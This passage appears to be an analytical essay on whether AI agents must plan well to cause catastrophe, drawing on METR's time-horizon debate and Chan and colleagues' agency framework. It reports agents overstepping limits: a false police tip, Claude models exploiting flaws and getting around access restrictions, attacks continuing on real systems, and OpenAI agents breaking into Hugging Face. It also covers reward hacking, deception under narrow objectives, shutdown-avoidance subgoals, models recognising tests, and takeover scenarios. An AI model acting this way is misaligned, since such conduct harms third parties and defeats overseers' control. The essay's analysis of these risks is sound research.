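Critics have questioned both the precision of METR's numbers and their meaning, and METR concedes most of the points about precision. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set. The other task lengths were estimates, and METR thinks one in five of these is off by more than a factor of four. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high. Correcting for this might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

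A handful of tasks can also change the result. Without the tasks that METR had published, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because it did very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original set had only six tasks between two and four hours, mostly cybersecurity contests, so a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training for those. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon actually fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few silly failures no longer flattened the fitted curve.

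The growth rate is much more reliable than any single horizon, because a twofold error in one model's horizon matters little when the horizons span a factor of thousands. In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans through the whole calculation. Systematic errors in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

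Even at a steady growth rate, some doublings of the time horizon are larger gains in ability than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart. Their curve predicted unseen results better than the standard method on all twelve of their measures. They do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' estimated ability directly, without converting it into time, the plot almost matched METR's original chart.

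The flat stretch also bears on the argument about planning. If errors simply accumulated with the time a task takes a human, half-hour tasks should be much harder for agents than two-minute ones. On METR's tasks they were not, so at least over that range, human time must be a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to go wrong.

A more practical objection is that an agent with a 50% success rate is of little use for work that is hard to check. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, said that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, which METR doesn't have. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because those at 50% and 80% have done so. But even 80% is ambiguous. *METR's data can't distinguish between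 trajectories* notes that it can mean succeeding 80% of the time at a task of average difficulty for its length, or at a random task of that length, and the two definitions give different horizons. The same analysis fitted several shapes of growth to the data, and the average date they gave for one-month horizons ranged from November 2027 to September 2028.

### Clean tasks and real work

The criticism most relevant to planning is that METR's tasks were unusually clean. Until the November update, they were self-contained, came with clear instructions, and had answers that a program could check. Real work often has none of these properties. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. Horizons also differ between fields. Horizons for mathematics are close to those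 for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR replies that horizons in the other fields have also grown exponentially, from lower starting points.

But the speed of that growth may differ between fields. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. In both fields a program can check the answer, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. LeCun now treats these two fields as exceptions.

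Internal figures from AI companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks set by its own employees than on METR's original ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success and found that those projected from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had no reliable measurements for these models, so his comparison uses horizons inferred from a general index of AI ability. It is therefore stronger evidence against extrapolating the chart than against METR's data.

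Epoch AI also tested the models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as it would grade an employee. The best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong later tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a follow-up from November 2026. None met the employee standard, not even the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI ability.

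Planning a research project takes foresight, since a good researcher considers what an experiment is likely to show before spending a month on it. A coding agent can mostly skip that step and just try an edit. A 12-hour horizon on coding tasks shows that language-model agents can stay on track through a long task, which the multiplying-errors argument gave reason to doubt. It doesn't show how much of the work they foresaw, because making fewer mistakes, fixing them faster and knowing more would also lengthen the horizon.

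Research planning and the design of new tests are better places to look for foresight, because feedback there comes late or is hard to interpret. On METR's evidence, agents are weaker at this work than at coding. LeCun would attribute that to the lack of a world model. An equally plausible explanation is that companies have trained their models much less on such work because they have had few ways to score it. If LeCun is right, agents should not improve at these tasks however long their coding horizons become. They have improved so far, judging by METR's test-design results, but one year's progress on one kind of task is weak evidence of a trend.

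## Could agents cause a catastrophe without planning well?

An agent that plans badly can still act. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) argued that AI systems would do new kinds of harm as developers gave them more agency. Planning was only one of the four things they meant by agency. They presented the paper at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, less than three months after the release of AutoGPT, which they cite as an example. The paper helps to separate the dangers that depend on planning from those that don't. It doesn't refute LeCun's premise that an AI must plan before it can threaten humanity, because it is about harm in general.

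### Agency as a matter of degree

Chan and colleagues define the four characteristics roughly as follows:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world with no human stepping in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
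- **Long-term planning:** how far someone has designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions far ahead, or both.

The last definition is looser than LeCun's because of its "or". A coding agent that repairs one fault after another makes decisions that depend on each other, even if it never predicts what an edit will do.

Philosophers, psychologists and economists define agency so differently that a yes-or-no test would mostly lead to arguments about the word. Chan and colleagues therefore say only that a system has more agency the more it has of these characteristics, especially in combination. Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that browsed the web, could take over some of that work, and a later system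 might need only the topic. There is no clear point in this progression at which a tool becomes an agent. A factory robot can run for long periods without an operator and still lack agency in their sense, because it affects only the product it is making.

They expect some harms to build up slowly from many small decisions. A single rent-setting algorithm, for instance, may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Training systems that recommend videos or posts to maximise long-term engagement rewards them for changing what their users want. As people delegate more decisions, humanity as a whole could also gradually lose power, or power could concentrate in the "coding elite" that builds and owns the systems.

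Chan and colleagues also expect harms that nobody has identified yet, and name two likely sources. One is reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. An AI trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners left the track and drove in circles, collecting points without finishing the race. The other is the pursuit of subgoals that help with almost any objective, such as getting money. Chan and colleagues cite early evidence that more reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express such goals, including persuading its operator not to shut it off, but they warn that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, raised a similar worry in September 2026, saying that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (reported in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of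 AI' explains how humanity could end*). Working out that a subgoal would help is a form of planning, which neither the boat-racing AI nor the rent algorithm needed.

According to the paper, language models planned poorly in 2023, but developers under pressure to deploy them will probably either overcome such limitations or ignore them. If developers ignore the limitations, harm can grow even while the models still plan poorly.

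### The false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which had a form for tips, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the agent wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the site contained no description. The agent asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields blank.

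A rough rating of this agent on the four scales would be:

| Characteristic | Degree | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | High | It had to invent the task as well as perform it |
| Directness of impact | High | The website was real and nobody approved the submission |
| Goal-directedness | Moderate | It acted as if the aim was to complete a task, but had no score to maximise |
| Long-term planning | Low | The form took a few steps, and nothing depended on what the police did next |

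Requiring a person to approve every form would have stopped the tip, and sending the same agent to a million pages would have produced many more false reports. Neither change would have affected how well the agent planned. But even with more reports, the harm would not have become existential. The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and a flood of such tips would waste detectives' time until someone closed the form.

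The blank contact fields are weak evidence about the agent's foresight. Anthropic had told the agent never to enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The agent followed the rule but still asked for a reply, which the blank fields made impossible. Anthropic thinks it was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. That fits an agent that fills in forms by pattern without considering who will read them, although it might have predicted the reader's reaction correctly if asked.

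Other cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) involve more skill. Claude models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that was meant to require a fee or an access token, and got around limits on the tool they used to fetch webpages. Anthropic said the impact was minimal. It described most of this behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. To get around an obstacle, an agent needs some idea of what its next action will achieve. These agents apparently had that, but gave too little weight to their actions' other effects.

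An earlier set of incidents shows the difference more clearly. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In September, Anthropic said it had edited a transcript to leave less doubt that the model was dealing with the real world. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely, but it still attacked. At least in words, the model had made the kind of prediction that LeCun says agents cannot make. Better predictions would not have helped here unless the model also gave them more weight.

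### Three routes to grave harm

If the AI plans little, a catastrophe needs direction or scale from another source. A person could supply the plan. For example, a criminal group can choose the target, assign the steps to agents, check the results and replan when something fails. Anthropic found in tests that two of its models, when using a computer, sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help to serious crimes, including efforts towards chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). In Carlsmith's argument, people could contain a system that does not seek power, since it would not resist them. This is less reassuring when criminals are using the system, because they would resist on its behalf by hiding it and restarting it.

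To end humanity, agents that plan poorly would need a human plan good enough to do it. Nobody is known to have such a plan, and very few people would want one. If the agents had to work out how to turn a local attack into a global one, they would be doing the planning themselves. A lasting dictatorship seems more plausible, because rulers with obedient agents would depend less on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. But the dictatorship would still have to become permanent, and people can reasonably disagree about whether rule by a few humans counts as humanity losing control of its future.

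Many agents could also together cause harm that none of them planned. If a million agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of making a serious mistake, they will make about 100 such mistakes a day. If the mistakes are independent, people can deal with them one at a time. But copies of the same model may all make the same mistake at once, which could disrupt payments or supplies over a wide area. This would be an existential catastrophe only if the disruption became irreversible before people could switch the agents off and restore services.

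A catastrophe could also develop slowly, without any sudden failure. Companies and governments could hand over one decision after another because their rivals were doing so, until nobody could follow the decisions or manage without the agents. This resembles the economic route that Tegmark described in 2023, and it could happen without any agent seeking power. But people would have to keep handing over control for years and then be unable to take it back, and Chan and colleagues stress that this would be a collective human choice, not an inevitability. This route is also hard to reconcile with weak planning, because a company that let an agent with little foresight run its business would tend to lose to one that didn't. Agents good enough for everyone to depend on would probably have to predict a good deal, at least within their own field.

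In the last route, an agent pursues a narrow score without foreseeing the side effects. The CoastRunners boat is a harmless case, and the cheating that METR found on its tasks is a similar, more recent one. Axios reported in the same February article that, in some tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants when told to "single-mindedly optimize a narrow objective". The harm could be much worse if the score were tied to a power grid or a financial market.

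But an agent that doesn't foresee its own shutdown has no reason to prevent it. The boat keeps circling until somebody turns it off. For such an agent to cause an existential catastrophe, its side effect would have to become global and irreversible before anyone intervened. Slow detection is plausible, since Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false tip. It is harder to identify a system that would let one unsupervised agent do that much damage in that time.

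### How LeCun and his critics read the incidents

During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and the other incidents of the year. He called them "totally preventable" and blamed the companies' sandboxes, the enclosed environments meant to isolate a program. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". These comments seem to conflict with his April remark at Brown University that agents without foresight "might be dangerous".

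The two statements are consistent if the danger is like that of a car with bad brakes, which can kill people but won't wipe out humanity, and which engineers know how to fix. According to 박, LeCun argued similarly in Seoul that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity.

His account of the incidents is less convincing. It roughly fits the false tip, because Anthropic's instructions left a gap, but not the cases in which Claude persisted by working around restrictions. A sandbox solves only part of the problem. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour, but a customer who wants an agent to book a flight has to let it act on real websites.

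A bigger difficulty with LeCun's remedy is that the world models he regards as crucial to safe action would, by his own premise, make AI able to threaten humanity for the first time. An agent with a good world model could foresee detectives reading an invented sighting, but it could also foresee someone switching it off. If research like his succeeds, he could no longer argue that AI doesn't plan, and would have to rely on his other arguments, such as the claim that engineers would have no reason to build in a desire to dominate.

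Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similarly calm conclusion, but their argument doesn't depend on language models being unable to plan. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to spread over decades as organisations adapt. They think a system's capability matters less than how much power people give it, which is close to what Chan and colleagues call directness of impact. They would place many defences against misuse outside the model, such as in filters that catch phishing emails. They also argue that organisations try a system on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones, and that a system that followed orders too literally would fail those early trials.

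This is a good answer to the narrow-score route, but it works best when the organisation using the system suffers from its failures. A company that runs a power station has much stronger reasons to test an agent carefully than a landlord whose software raises rents across a city. Chan and colleagues think hype and investment will often overcome such caution, and that developers may accept harms that fall on other people.

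Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, worries about agents that plan well. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues argue that current training methods could produce agents that deceive people or protect themselves from shutdown, without anyone intending it. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would have a world model and answer questions with explicit probabilities, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. LeCun, by contrast, wants to give agents a world model. On the scales of Chan and colleagues, Bengio's design would keep long-range prediction but minimize directness of impact and goal-directedness.

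Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, expects trouble much sooner. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things as humans do now, and that an individual could no more stop them than stop the US military. His personal judgment was that the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

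Christiano's reason begins like the narrow-score route. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that training rewards a model for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. But the AI in his scenario could also recruit human allies, play people with conflicting goals off against each other, and create confusion about who was responsible, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). That requires predicting how people will react. He also told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there was a 1 in 3 chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. So his warning is mostly about systems that will plan much better than today's agents. He and LeCun disagree more about how soon such systems will arrive, and what they would do, than about whether a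 takeover requires planning.

The incidents Anthropic assessed in September support the first part of Christiano's argument better than the second. The models kept attacking when they should have stopped, but they kept to the exercises they had been given, didn't coordinate with other agents and didn't hide evidence. In some cases they tried to stop the task. Christiano also cited a separate test in which an agent had deceived people, and he warned that AI systems can recognise a test and change their behaviour. If AI systems commonly do this, the early trials on which Narayanan and Kapoor rely will be less informative. An agent with little foresight can't behave well during a trial in order to gain power later, so the trials should work better against the agents in the three routes than against the ones Christiano fears.
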